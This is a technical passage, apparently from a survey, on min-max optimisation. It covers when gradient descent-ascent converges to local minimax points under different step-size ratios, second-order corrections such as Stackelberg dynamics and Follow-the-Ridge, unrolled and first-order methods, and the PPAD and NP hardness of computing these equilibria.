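At degenerate points, GDA can fail to settle at a local minimax point, or it can settle at a point that isn't one. The origin is a local minimax point of −x² + 2xy, as the previous section showed, but H_yy is 0 there and the trace of J is 2 for every τ, so GDA never settles at it. For x² + 2xy + y³, the trace is −2 and the determinant is 4τ, so the origin is stable for every τ. It isn't a local minimax point, because at x = 0 the follower gains by raising y. *Two-timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points* (2023) shows that GDA with a fast follower avoids some of these non-strict solutions, and it studies the extragradient method as an alternative. That method takes a trial step, computes the gradient where the step ends, and applies this gradient from the original position. For f = xy with equal step sizes below 1, this makes the iterates spiral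 inward instead of outward.

An infinite ratio can't be used in practice, but Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, prove that a finite one is enough at any regular stationary point, meaning one where H_yy and the Schur complement are both invertible. Each such point has a finite τ\* such that, for every τ above τ\*, the point is stable if and only if it is a strict local minimax point. For a strict local minimax point, they compute the exact threshold as the largest positive real eigenvalue of a matrix built from the second derivatives at that point. For any other regular stationary point, they give a value of τ above which the point is guaranteed to be unstable, though it may become unstable at a smaller τ.

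Below the threshold, stability can come and go. One of Fiez and Ratliff's examples, after rescaling, is

f = x₁² + 2x₁y₁ + ½y₁² − ½x₂² + 2x₂y₂ − y₂².

The origin is a false solution because f curves upwards in y₁. The first pair of variables is stable for τ below 2 and the second for τ above 1/2, so GDA converges to the false solution when τ is between 1/2 and 2, which includes equal step sizes. A small increase in τ from just below 1/2 can therefore make GDA start converging to the false solution.

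Jin and colleagues also prove that no single τ works for every game, which may seem to contradict the theorem of Fiez and Ratliff. Suppose a program uses the ratio R, and consider

f(x, y) = −x² + 2xy/√R − y²/(2R).

The origin is a strict local minimax point with H_xx = −2 and H_yy = −1/R, so its threshold is 2R, twice whatever ratio the program uses. Both theorems hold because Fiez and Ratliff fix the point before choosing τ, while Jin and colleagues fix τ before choosing the game. In a game with finitely many strict local minimax points, any τ above the largest of their thresholds makes them all stable. But calculating those thresholds requires the second derivatives at the solutions the program is trying to find. Jin and colleagues suggest thinking of their limit as GDA with a ratio that rises very slowly during the run.

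### How large a ratio is enough near a solution

A bound on the curvature of f can replace knowledge of the solution itself. Li, Farnia and colleagues (2022), in *On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent*, let L be an upper bound on the size of the three blocks H_xx, H_xy and H_yy at a strict local minimax point, and let μ be the smallest downward curvature of f in y. The condition number κ = L/μ is large when the follower's problem is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. Li and colleagues prove that any ratio above κ gives local convergence if the steps are small enough. They also prove that no smaller ratio is safe, using the game

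f(x, y) = −(L/2)x² + Lxy − (μ/2)y².

Here H_xx/H_yy = L/μ = κ, so the threshold is exactly κ, and GDA fails at every ratio up to κ for any step size. The quadratic −3x² + 4xy − y² is also a worst case, since L = 6 and μ = 2 give κ = 3. At other points the threshold can be far below κ, and at a local Nash equilibrium it is zero.

Li and colleagues show that once τ is at least 2κ, the number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to τ, so raising τ further only slows the leader down. With τ = 2κ, GDA needs nearly as few steps as gradient descent on φ, although it never computes φ or its gradient. In their experiments on random quadratics with κ = 100, setting τ to 20,000 made y climb for about the first thousand steps while x barely moved, and then x began to descend. With τ = 200, x and y improved together. With τ well below 200, GDA was even faster on one of the functions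 but diverged on another.

An earlier theorem by Lin, Jin and Jordan had used a ratio of order κ². Li and colleagues were trying to explain why GAN training often works with similar step sizes for both networks. Their result brings theory closer to practice but doesn't fully explain this, since κ can itself be very large. The result is also local, so it guarantees convergence only from a start close enough to the solution, and it gives no bound on how close that must be.

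### Convergence from any starting point

Stability at a point doesn't prevent GDA from circling somewhere else, as Fiez and Ratliff acknowledge. In *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics*, Mourrat (2026) constructs a function f whose only stationary point is a Nash equilibrium at the origin, near which f ≈ 0.127x² + xy − 0.127y². Continuous-time GDA with τ = 1 converges to the equilibrium when it starts nearby, but from a whole region further out it follows closed loops around it. This happens even though f satisfies a Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition in each variable, and Mourrat shows that it can happen even if f is strongly convex in x.

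The PŁ condition for the follower is

½‖∇ᵧf(x, y)‖² ≥ μ(φ(x) − f(x, y)) for every x and y.

The right-hand side measures how much the follower could still gain, so the follower's gradient can be zero only at a best response. Strongly concave functions satisfy the condition, as do some functions that aren't concave and have many best responses. For smooth functions that satisfy it, GDA with a ratio of order κ² reaches points where the gradient of φ is as small as desired, from any starting point and even if f is not convex in x. These points are approximately stationary for φ but need not be global minima.

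The proofs track a quantity that combines φ(x) with how much the follower could still gain. A step in x can increase this possible gain. But if the follower is fast enough, the decrease in φ and the reduction in possible gain from the step in y together outweigh the increase, so the total falls. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) extends this argument to problems with separate constraints on x and y, where the algorithm projects each variable back onto its constraint set after every step.

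In October 2026, Ha proved in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* that the ratio does have to be as large as κ², which had been an open question. For every ratio below a small constant times κ², and every schedule of non-increasing step sizes, Ha constructs a game in which the gradient of φ stays large throughout the run, even without noise. The leader controls two numbers, and φ is a round bowl with its minimum at the centre. The follower's reply has the right strength but is always a quarter turn behind the best response, so the leader's step points sideways instead of towards the centre, and x circles the bowl.

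With κ = 100, a ratio just above 100 is therefore enough near a strict local minimax point, but a global guarantee for the PŁ class needs a ratio of order 10,000. Ha's theorem doesn't settle whether functions that are strongly concave in y also need the larger ratio, because a hard game in the PŁ class need not be strongly concave in y.

Ratios above order κ² don't help either. With exact gradients, GDA at the best fixed ratio needs on the order of κ²/ε² steps to reduce the gradient of φ to ε. Noisy gradients, such as those estimated from samples, add a term of order κ⁴/ε⁴. Smoothed-AGDA, a variant that ties x loosely to a running average of its past values, reduces these terms to about κ/ε² and κ²/ε⁴. Ha concludes that plain GDA can't match these rates by tuning its step sizes if the ratio stays fixed and the steps never grow. None of these guarantees covers neural networks in general, because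 the PŁ condition rules out replies that are locally but not globally best, and the attacker or discriminator may have such replies.

### Alternating updates

In the version of GDA described above, both players compute their gradients at the same pair (x_t, y_t). In alternating GDA, x moves first and y then uses the new x:

y_{t+1} = y_t + τη ∇ᵧf(x_{t+1}, y_t).

This is closer to the order of play in the game, and *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) describes it as the more natural model of how people train GANs. But the follower takes only one step, so it reacts to the leader's move without reaching a full best response.

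Simultaneous and alternating GDA behave differently on −3x² + 4xy − y² when the step sizes are finite. If the follower's step size τη is small enough that the follower doesn't overshoot, simultaneous GDA converges when τ > 3/(1 − 2η) and alternating GDA converges when τ > 3/(1 + 6η). With η = 0.1, the thresholds are 3.75 and about 1.9. As η tends to 0, both thresholds approach 3 because the two algorithms then follow the same continuous path. With η = 0.35, alternating GDA converges even at equal step sizes, which simultaneous GDA never does on this function.

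For f = xy, alternation stops the outward spiral. If the step sizes are equal and η is below 2, the pair (x, y) stays on a closed curve around the origin, and the average of its positions approaches the solution. Nan, Iyengar and Das Gupta (2025), in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, prove that the error of this average shrinks like 1/T in zero-sum games with an interior Nash equilibrium, such as one in which both players use every action with positive probability. Their numerical analysis suggests that the error shrinks only like 1/√T under simultaneous GDA. For games without an interior equilibrium, they prove the 1/T rate only locally. *AltGDA Achieves Global O(1/T) Ergodic Convergence in Matrix Games* (2026) has since proved it globally for games given by a finite table.

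Other recent work combines alternation with small changes to the update. *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization* (2024) adds an extrapolation step, and this method matches the convergence rate of extragradient with half as many gradient computations per iteration. *Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization* (2026) has each player undo a fraction of its previous move. For functions strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y, the alternating version needs a number of steps proportional to κ, while the simultaneous version needs at least κ^1.5.

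These gains are in speed, and they apply to convex-concave problems, where min-max and max-min are equal. For the harder class that Ha studied, alternating GDA needs a ratio of order κ², as simultaneous GDA does. Ha's proof does not rule out step sizes that rise and fall or change sign, however. *Min-Max Optimization Is Strictly Easier Than Variational Inequalities* (2025) gives a reason to try them. It finds that, on quadratic functions, GDA with negative or complex step sizes can converge faster than any method that treats the two players symmetrically, including extragradient and momentum methods. A negative step size moves a player in the direction that worsens its own objective.

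## Updates that anticipate the follower's reply

GDA updates the leader using the gradient of f with y held fixed, and relies on a fast follower to keep that gradient accurate. How fast the follower must be depends on second derivatives at a solution the algorithm hasn't found yet. An algorithm can instead compute at each step how the follower's reply will shift when x changes, and include that shift in the updates.

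### Differentiating through the best response

Suppose ∇ᵧf = 0 at some pair (x, y) and H_yy is invertible there. By the implicit function theorem, every nearby x then has a nearby reply r(x) at which ∇ᵧf is still zero. Differentiating ∇ᵧf(x, r(x)) = 0 with respect to x gives

H_yx + H_yy Dr = 0, so Dr = −H_yy⁻¹H_yx,

where Dr holds the derivatives of r. A change in x affects the payoff directly and also through the reply, and the chain rule adds the two effects:

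Df = ∇ₓf − H_xy H_yy⁻¹∇ᵧf.

In the Stackelberg gradient dynamics that Fiez and colleagues proposed in 2020, the leader steps down this total derivative and the follower keeps its ordinary step:

x_{t+1} = x_t − η Df(x_t, y_t)

y_{t+1} = y_t + τη ∇ᵧf(x_t, y_t)

If y is already a best response, ∇ᵧf is zero and so is the correction, as Danskin's theorem requires. The correction matters while y is still catching up. Moving y by −H_yy⁻¹∇ᵧf would be one step of Newton's method towards r(x), and Df is approximately the slope in x that the leader would find after that step. For quadratic functions this is exact. With f = −3x² + 4xy − y²,

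Df = (−6x + 4y) − 4 × (−1/2) × (4x − 2y) = 2x

at every pair (x, y). This is the slope of φ(x) = x², so the leader descends φ wherever the follower happens to be.

At a stationary point, the derivative of Df with respect to x is the Schur complement, and its derivative with respect to y is zero, so small errors in y don't affect the leader's update to first order. The eigenvalues of the continuous-time dynamics are those of τH_yy and the negatives of those of the Schur complement. They are all real, so there is no rotation near the solution, and all negative exactly when the point is a strict local minimax point. GDA converges to the solution of −3x² + 4xy − y² only when τ is above 3, but the Stackelberg dynamics converge to it at any τ. They also move away from the false solution of 3x² + 4xy + y², where GDA with equal steps converges.

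Fiez and colleagues prove a local rate for zero-sum games. Let α be the smallest eigenvalue across −H_yy and the Schur complement divided by τ, and let β be the largest absolute eigenvalue of the whole Hessian. If the start is close enough and the step size is suitable, the error after t steps is at most a constant times (1 − α²/(2β²))^t. The bound can be very loose. For −3x² + 4xy − y² with τ just above 1, it gives a reduction of about 3% per step, whereas with τ = 1 and η = 1/2, (x, y) reaches the origin in two steps. A second theorem covers starts further away. If the updates are Lipschitz and the steps small, the iteration converges to a saddle point of the dynamics only from a negligible set of starts. So if it converges, it almost surely converges to a strict local minimax point, but convergence is not guaranteed.

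Fiez and colleagues prove almost sure local convergence with noisy gradients if the estimates are unbiased and the leader's steps become negligible relative to the follower's. They explain in their 2019 paper that the leader has to be slower because its update is derived from the follower's reaction curve. The unbiasedness condition is hard to meet in practice because inverting an unbiased estimate of H_yy, such as one from a random batch of training data, does not give an unbiased estimate of H_yy⁻¹.

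The update does not require forming H_yy or its inverse, which would be impractical for large neural networks. If the follower has a million parameters, H_yy has 10¹² entries, which take up four terabytes as 32-bit numbers. The update needs only the vector v that solves H_yy v = ∇ᵧf. The conjugate gradient algorithm finds v by successive approximation, using the matrix only to multiply vectors. Automatic differentiation computes each product with about as much computation as a few gradients, without storing the matrix. Ten iterations therefore add ten products with H_yy, and one with H_xy at the end. Fiez and colleagues used this method to train a GAN with millions of parameters.

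The total derivative does not exist where H_yy is singular, as it is everywhere for f = xy. In their GAN experiments, Fiez and colleagues replace H_yy in the correction with H_yy − cI, where I is the identity matrix and c is a small positive number. For xy, this changes the leader's slope from y to y + x/c, and the path spirals inward instead of circling endlessly as it does under GDA. The replacement does not move the stationary points, but a large c can remove the guarantee against false solutions. For 3x² + 4xy + y² with c = 4, the leader's slope is 14x + 8y, and the false solution is stable for every τ below 7, compared with every τ below 3 under GDA.

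In a general-sum game the correction does not vanish at the follower's best response, because the leader may still want to change the reply that is best for the follower. For example, suppose von Stackelberg's two firms produce x and y and sell at the price 1 − x − y. The leader's profit is x(1 − x − y), and its slope with y fixed is 1 − 2x − y. If both firms follow their own slopes, they settle at the Nash outcome, x = y = 1/3, and earn 1/9 each. But the follower's best response is (1 − x)/2, so the follower produces half a unit less for each extra unit the leader produces. Accounting for this adds x/2 to the leader's slope and moves the resting point to x = 1/2 and y = 1/4, where the leader earns 1/8. The theory is weaker for general-sum games, because the dynamics can also have stable points that are not equilibria.

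### Correcting the follower's step

Wang and colleagues leave the leader's step as it is in GDA and change the follower's. They call the set of points where y is a local best response a ridge, because f slopes down on both sides of it in the y direction. A leader's step from the ridge normally leaves y behind. Their algorithm, Follow-the-Ridge, moves y by the amount that the ridge is about to shift:

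x_{t+1} = x_t − η ∇ₓf

y_{t+1} = y_t + τη ∇ᵧf + η H_yy⁻¹H_yx ∇ₓf

The last term is Dr multiplied by the leader's step. For −3x² + 4xy − y² the ridge is the line y = 2x, and H_yy⁻¹H_yx = −2. On the ridge, ∇ₓf = 2x and ∇ᵧf = 0, so one step gives

x_{t+1} = (1 − 2η)x_t and y_{t+1} = 2x_t − 4ηx_t = 2x_{t+1}.

The new pair is again on the ridge. If the players start off the ridge, each step multiplies the gap y − 2x by 1 − 2τη, regardless of the leader's move. The positions (x, y) below come from runs that all start at (1, 2), with η = 0.1 and τ = 1.

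| Step | GDA | Stackelberg gradient | Follow-the-Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.80, 2.00) | (0.80, 2.00) | (0.80, 1.60) |
| 2 | (0.48, 1.92) | (0.64, 1.92) | (0.64, 1.28) |
| 3 | (0.00, 1.73) | (0.51, 1.79) | (0.51, 1.02) |
| 4 | (−0.69, 1.38) | (0.41, 1.64) | (0.41, 0.82) |

Under GDA, y lags behind the ridge, so the leader's slope is too steep and x overshoots the solution. Under the Stackelberg dynamics, y also lags, but the leader's slope is corrected for the lag. Under Follow-the-Ridge, y does not lag.

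Near a stationary point, Follow-the-Ridge has the same real eigenvalues as the Stackelberg dynamics. Wang and colleagues assume that H_yy is invertible everywhere and prove that, with suitable step sizes, every strictly stable point of the algorithm is a local minimax point and every local minimax point is stable. All small errors shrink near a strictly stable point, but "stable" here allows some errors to stay the same size to first order, so the theorem guarantees convergence to strict local minimax points but not to every local minimax point.

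Because its eigenvalues are real, Follow-the-Ridge can also use momentum, in which each player repeats a fraction of its previous move. Momentum speeds up ordinary gradient descent but tends to make rotation worse, so researchers have tried negative momentum for GDA. With α and β as before (but without dividing the Schur complement by τ), Follow-the-Ridge needs on the order of (β/α)² steps to reach a given accuracy without momentum, and on the order of β/α with it. The guarantee also holds when the gradients are rescaled by fixed positive definite matrices, which is a simplified version of what GAN optimisers do.

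Each step of Follow-the-Ridge takes about as much computation as a step of the Stackelberg dynamics, since both require solving one linear system in H_yy, and both methods fail where H_yy is singular. Follow-the-Ridge also makes the follower's step depend on the leader's gradient. This works when one program controls both networks, but it means the algorithm computes the equilibrium rather than describing how a separate attacker would behave. For general-sum games, Wang and colleagues combine the two methods by giving the leader the total derivative and the follower the correction.

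### Differentiating through the follower's algorithm

Both methods use the exact slope of the best response, which only second derivatives can supply. Unrolling replaces the best response by the result of a few ordinary ascent steps. Pearlmutter and Siskind suggested this for minimax problems in 2008, and Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, brought it to GANs. Before each leader step, the program copies y and runs k steps of gradient ascent on the copy, with x fixed. Call the result y_k(x, y). The leader then takes a gradient step on

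f_k(x, y) = f(x, y_k(x, y)),

whose slope in x is

∇ₓf(x, y_k) + (∂y_k/∂x)ᵀ ∇ᵧf(x, y_k).

The program discards the copy, and the real y takes one ordinary step. If the follower took k steps for each of the leader's, the leader would use only the first term of this gradient. The second term comes from differentiating through the ascent steps and accounts for how a change in x would have altered them. Metz and colleagues unroll only the follower because only the inner problem has to be solved again for each choice the leader makes.

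The quadratic example shows how much the second term adds. Since −3x² + 4xy − y² = x² − (y − 2x)², each ascent step of size 1/4 halves the gap y − 2x. After k steps the gap has shrunk by q = 1/2^k, and the leader's slope is

2x + 4q(y − 2x) with the first term alone, and 2x + 4q²(y − 2x) with both.

The correct slope is 2x. With k = 5, including the second term reduces the error from 0.125 to about 0.004 times the gap. In continuous time, a single unrolled step makes the solution stable at every τ.

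When k = 0, the surrogate f_k is f itself. As k grows, the copy approaches a local best response, if one exists, and the second term vanishes. Each leader step requires k extra ascent steps, and the program must keep their intermediate results in memory to differentiate through them. Metz and colleagues give no convergence theorem.

Unrolling can also make false solutions more attractive. With the objective 3x² + 4xy + y² = (y + 2x)² − x², the worst case is infinite for every x because the follower can increase y without bound. But gradient ascent does not move the follower from y = −2x, even though this point minimizes the objective over y. If y is slightly off this line, the unrolled steps magnify the gap, and the leader's gradient update mainly moves x to close it, which keeps the follower where its gradient is zero. With one unrolled step of size 1/4, the false solution at the origin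 is stable for all τ below 8, and with five steps, it is stable for all τ below about 230.

The leader in this example is minimising the payoff that a particular algorithm achieves, and it profits from that algorithm's weakness. Fiez, Ratliff and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, make such an objective explicit. Maximising a function that isn't concave is NP-hard in general, so they give the follower a fixed list of algorithms A₁, …, A_m, such as gradient ascent from several random starting points. The follower runs them all and keeps the best result. The leader minimises

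g(x) = E max over i of f(x, Aᵢ(x)),

where E averages over random choices such as the starting points. In contrast to unrolling, the algorithms start afresh each time and not from the current y. So g depends on x alone, and the game has become an ordinary minimisation problem.

If f is bounded and has Lipschitz first and second derivatives, and each algorithm's output changes smoothly with x, then stochastic subgradient descent finds a point that is stationary for g to within ε in order 1/ε⁴ gradient computations. A smoothed version of g decreases almost steadily on average along the way, so the iteration can't cycle. If the algorithms use no randomness, a different method needs only about 1/ε³ computations, or 1/ε² with a worse dependence on the length of the list.

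The theorem's bound on the leader's steps depends on how smooth the follower's algorithms are. T steps of gradient ascent with step size ρ can magnify a small change in x by up to (1 + ρL)^T, where L bounds the second derivatives of f. If ρL = 0.1, this factor is 1.6 for 5 steps, which is typical of GAN training, and 45 for 40 steps, which is typical of adversarial training. The bound grows with roughly the fourth power of the magnification, so going from 5 to 40 ascent steps raises it about 100,000-fold or more. If f is strongly concave in y, the magnification never exceeds the condition number, however large T is.

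No algorithm can beat the best response, so g(x) never exceeds φ(x), and a leader that minimises g may underestimate its loss. In the previous example, suppose the follower always starts at y = 1. The leader then chooses x close to −1/2, which puts the starting point almost exactly where ascent gets stuck. Random starting points prevent this, because a single x can't put them all where ascent gets stuck.

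A good list can also do better than a local search. In the earlier game 0.2xy − cos y, a local search can end at x = −1, where a distant reply leaves the leader far worse off than it expects. The same happens here if the follower climbs only from y = 3. If the follower also climbs from y = −3 and keeps the better result, g equals φ once both climbs converge, and the leader chooses the Stackelberg solution, x = 0. Whether a minimiser of g is safe against a real opponent depends on whether the list contains the reply that opponent would find. Fiez and colleagues tested the method only on small, conceptual examples, and describe scaling it to standard benchmarks as future work.

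### Solutions where the follower's curvature vanishes

Stackelberg dynamics and Follow-the-Ridge need an invertible H_yy, and GDA finds a local minimax point reliably only if the point is strict. But networks with more parameters than they need often have directions in which the payoff is flat. Chae, Kim and Kim (2023) therefore posed the title of their paper, *Is There a First-Order Method that Only Converges to Local Minimax Optima?*, as an open problem. A first-order method may use values and gradients of f but not second derivatives. In ordinary minimisation, gradient descent comes close to converging only to local minima, since it almost surely avoids every stationary point with a direction of downward curvature.

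Answering this requires a second-order condition that makes sense when H_yy is singular, and *Two-timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points*, by the same three researchers, gives one. Suppose f has no curvature along some direction v of the follower, and the leader makes a move u for which uᵀH_xy v is not zero. The follower can then raise the payoff by moving along v with no second-order loss, which can make up for any downward curvature along u. So only the moves that the follower cannot answer along any flat direction need checking. The restricted Schur complement is the usual Schur complement limited to those moves, with H_yy inverted only along directions where it has curvature. At a calm local minimax point, neither the restricted Schur complement nor −H_yy has downward curvature. For −x² + 2xy, the follower can answer every move along its flat direction, so there are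 no moves left to check and the origin satisfies the condition.

Flat directions also explain why a larger τ isn't enough to make GDA converge. They add pairs of eigenvalues close to ±iσ√τ, where σ measures the mixed derivatives along the flat directions, so a larger τ speeds up the rotation without damping it. The extragradient method damps rotation, so its two-timescale version reaches some points that GDA almost surely avoids, including the origin of xy. Chae and colleagues also prove that, for large τ and small enough steps, two-timescale extragradient almost surely avoids stationary points that clearly violate the new condition, provided H_yy and the restricted Schur complement are not both singular.

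The damping is sometimes too weak. For −x² + 2xy the eigenvalues are 1 ± i√(4τ − 1), so the rotation comes with outward growth. When τ is large, the damping wins only if the follower's step size exceeds 1/2, while the theory allows steps only up to about 0.3. Kim and Kim (2024), in *Double-Step Alternating Extragradient with Increasing Timescale Separation for Finding Local Minimax Points*, solve this by letting the follower react to an exaggerated leader's move. The follower computes its gradient not at x but at

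x − √τ η ∇ₓf,

which is √τ times as far as the leader's own step. Near a solution, this has the effect of subtracting √τ η H_yx H_xy from H_yy. The follower's problem gains downward curvature in exactly the flat directions that caused the rotation, and the stationary points don't move.

If the full Hessian is invertible, a stationary point satisfies the second-order condition exactly when this method is stable there for all sufficiently large τ, with any follower step size below 1/L. Kim and Kim also let τ grow slightly more slowly than the square root of the number of steps, which removes the need to know the threshold. This version still converges locally, but they could not prove that it avoids bad points. On −x² + 2xy, the method converged with τ = 20 and with growing τ, but not with τ = 2. GDA, plain extragradient and an ordinary alternating version all failed.

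These results don't answer the question, because a point can pass the second-order condition without being a local minimax point. For example, the origin of x² + 2xy + y³ passes, although the follower can gain there by raising y. Chae and colleagues wonder whether the definition is at fault. They point out that the origin is a local minimax point of functions like −x² + 2xy even when y is limited to [−1, 1], where the leader would do better to choose an x beyond 2. This objection is weak because φ(x) = 2|x| − x² has a local minimum at 0 and lower values further away, as many functions do. Their alternative definition lets the follower reply only in directions where H_yy has curvature. It would fit gradient methods better, but it rules out replies that a real follower could make.

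### Adding comparisons to gradients

In November 2026 Hu and Simchi-Levi gave a partial answer, an algorithm that compares values of f as well as using its gradients. It starts with a modified GDA step that uses an extra variable v, of the same size as y:

x_{t+1} = x_t − η ∇ₓf

ỹ = y_t + τη [∇ᵧf − s(y_t − v_t)]

v_{t+1} = v_t + ηs(y_t − v_t)

The term with s pulls y towards v, and v slowly follows y. Over short times v hardly moves, so the pull acts like extra downward curvature of size s in y. At a stationary point v equals y, so the pull disappears. For −x² + 2xy and large τ, the extra curvature makes the origin stable if s is below 2.

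The program then draws a random point ŷ within a distance ℓ of ỹ. It moves the follower there only if f(x_{t+1}, ŷ) exceeds f(x_{t+1}, ỹ) by more than a margin. As the gradient and the gap between y and v go to zero, so does the margin. If the iteration is settling at a point where the follower could still gain, the margin eventually falls below that gain and a random draw moves y away. Each update uses one gradient and two values of f, so the method is first-order.

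Suitable values of s, τ and ℓ depend on the unknown solution, so the algorithm works in trials and abandons a trial when a step exceeds a shrinking limit. At first it restarts near the current position with smaller s and ℓ and a larger τ. After a set number of failures, it restarts from points drawn from a normal distribution around the original start.

Both of the paper's theorems assume that f has continuous second derivatives and that one constant L bounds its Hessian everywhere.

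- **Local convergence.** Let (x\*, y\*) be a calm local minimax point at which the full Hessian is invertible; H_yy may be singular. From every start close enough to it, the algorithm makes a bounded number of restarts and then either stops at that point or converges to it geometrically, whatever the random draws.
- **Global convergence.** Suppose also that the full Hessian is invertible at every stationary point and that at least one calm local minimax point exists. From any start that isn't stationary, the algorithm almost surely makes finitely many restarts and converges to a calm local minimax point.

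Under the second theorem's assumptions, the limit is a local minimax point, as Chae and colleagues asked, and not just a point that passes a derivative test. But the theorem relies on random restarts eventually landing near a solution, and the chance of that falls exponentially with the number of variables. Hu and Simchi-Levi give no bound on the total number of steps. In *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods*, Dong, Yao and Zhang (2026) prove a bound of order 1/ε² under a regularity condition, but for stationary points at which y need not even be a local maximum.

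Hu and Simchi-Levi tested the updates on small functions with a false solution at the origin, where the follower's gain is too small to show up in second derivatives. In 30 runs that started very close to the origin, their method left it and approached true solutions. Both extragradient methods and the new method without its comparisons failed to reach a solution. On xy, where the origin is a true solution, y kept jumping indefinitely when the margin was set to zero. These tests show what the comparisons and the margin do, but they don't test the full algorithm because they used hand-picked parameters and no restarts. Because the runs started next to the false solution, they also give little evidence of how often extragradient would end up there from an ordinary start.

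The general question remains open for points that aren't calm, such as the origin for f(x, y) = −(x − y³)², and for points where the full Hessian is singular. The Hessian is singular at the solutions of sin(x + y), for example, because they form lines along which f is constant. Networks with surplus parameters also tend to have connected families of solutions, so the theorems don't yet cover the case that made singular curvature a practical concern.

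## How hard the equilibrium is to compute

The algorithm of Hu and Simchi-Levi almost surely reaches a local minimax point under certain assumptions, but without a bound on the number of steps. Complexity theorists study whether any algorithm could have such a bound. The answer depends on the solution concept, and papers use phrases like "local min-max point" and "local equilibrium" for several different concepts.

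Stackelberg equilibria and local minimax points both reflect who moves first. Most hardness results concern a weaker target, a first-order stationary point. This is a pair (x, y) at which neither player can gain more than ε, to first order, by moving to another permitted action:

∇ₓf(x, y)·(x′ − x) ≥ −ε and ∇ᵧf(x, y)·(y′ − y) ≤ ε for every permitted x′ and y′.

When ε = 0, these are the fixed points of projected GDA, which projects x and y back onto X and Y after each step. If X and Y are compact and convex and f is smooth, such a point always exists, because every continuous map from a compact convex set to itself has a fixed point (Brouwer's theorem). The definition doesn't depend on which player moves first.

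The earlier game f(x, y) = y² − 2xy on [−1, 1] has no local minimax points, and none of its first-order stationary points is a Stackelberg equilibrium. The Stackelberg equilibria are (0, 1) and (0, −1), while the stationary points are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, −1). At each stationary point, the follower is playing its worst possible reply. At (1, 1), for instance, the payoff is −1, but the reply y = −1 would make it 3.

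| Target | Always exists on compact convex sets? | Depends on who moves first? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg equilibrium | yes | yes | NP-hard to find |
| Local minimax point | no | yes | NP-hard to recognise |
| First-order stationary point | yes | no | PPAD-complete to find |

### NP-hardness

NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

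Finding the follower's best response can already be NP-hard. Suppose we want to split a group of people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite teams. This problem, called maximum cut, is NP-hard. Give each person i a number yᵢ between 0 and 1, and let f be the sum of yᵢ + yⱼ − 2yᵢyⱼ over all pairs of rivals. A pair adds 1 if one number is 0 and the other is 1, and adds nothing if both are 0 or both are 1. Since f is linear in each yᵢ separately, it has a maximum at which every number is 0 or 1, and this maximum gives the best teams. A leader who faces such a follower can't quickly compute φ even at a single x.

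The leader's problem can be just as hard. If f depends on x alone, the game is an ordinary nonconvex minimisation, and (x, y) is a local minimax point exactly when x is a local minimum. Even checking whether x is a local minimum is NP-hard in general. The second-order test needs only linear algebra, so the hard cases are those where it is inconclusive. *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games* (2024) notes that it is also NP-hard to decide whether a Nash equilibrium exists, or to check whether a given point is a strict local Nash equilibrium.

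### Problems that always have a solution

A first-order stationary point always exists, whereas many NP-hard problems are hard because a solution may not exist. Researchers therefore measure the difficulty of finding a stationary point with smaller complexity classes, each based on a reason a solution must exist.

Christos Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD in 1994 using a search problem on a network of 2ⁿ points. Each point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the network consists of separate lines and loops. The network is too large to write down, so it is described by a short program that computes each point's neighbours. Given the start of one line, the task is to find another end of a line. One must exist because the line has to stop somewhere, but following the line can take about 2ⁿ steps. PPAD contains the problems that reduce to this one. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast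 algorithm for it would solve all of them quickly, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player general-sum game is PPAD-complete, and nobody has found a fast algorithm for it.

CLS (continuous local search) is a smaller class inside PPAD. Its version of the network gives each point a number, called a potential, that rises along every arrow. The potential rules out loops and measures progress. Ordinary minimisation has a potential because every sufficiently small gradient step lowers f. Fearnley and colleagues proved in 2021 that finding a fixed point of gradient descent is CLS-complete, but the difficulty appears only at extremely high accuracy. For moderate ε, gradient descent needs about 1/ε² steps. GDA lacks this potential because one player lowers f while the other raises it.

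### Finding a stationary point is PPAD-hard

In 2021, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved that finding a first-order stationary point is in PPAD and is PPAD-hard under coupled constraints. The hardness holds at moderate accuracy, where minimisation is easy.

Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints*, gave a much simpler proof. It starts with a field F that attaches an arrow to every point of a cube, and asks where a particle that always moves against the arrows could come to rest. If F is the gradient of some function, the particle moves downhill. Other fields can drive it in circles, and finding a resting point is PPAD-hard even when F is linear. The proof turns the field into a game with payoff

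f(x, y) = (x − y)·F(x),

and a coupled constraint that keeps every coordinate of y within a small distance Δ of the same coordinate of x. When x and y are nearly equal, both players' gradients push them against the arrows of F, so a stationary point of the game is approximately a resting point of the field. This f is only quadratic in x and linear in y.

Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, gave another simple proof using games where f(x, y) = −f(y, x). In these games, finding a stationary point with x = y is PPAD-complete even without coupled constraints. If both players start at the same place and follow the same rule, as in GDA with τ = 1, x and y stay equal. So no such rule can quickly reach a stationary point in all these games unless PPAD equals P, the class of problems with fast algorithms.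 The result doesn't cover GDA with unequal step sizes, because unequal steps break the symmetry.

In most machine-learning problems, one player's choice doesn't restrict the other's. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, February 2026) settled this case by proving that finding a stationary point is PPAD-hard even when every variable can range freely from 0 to 1.

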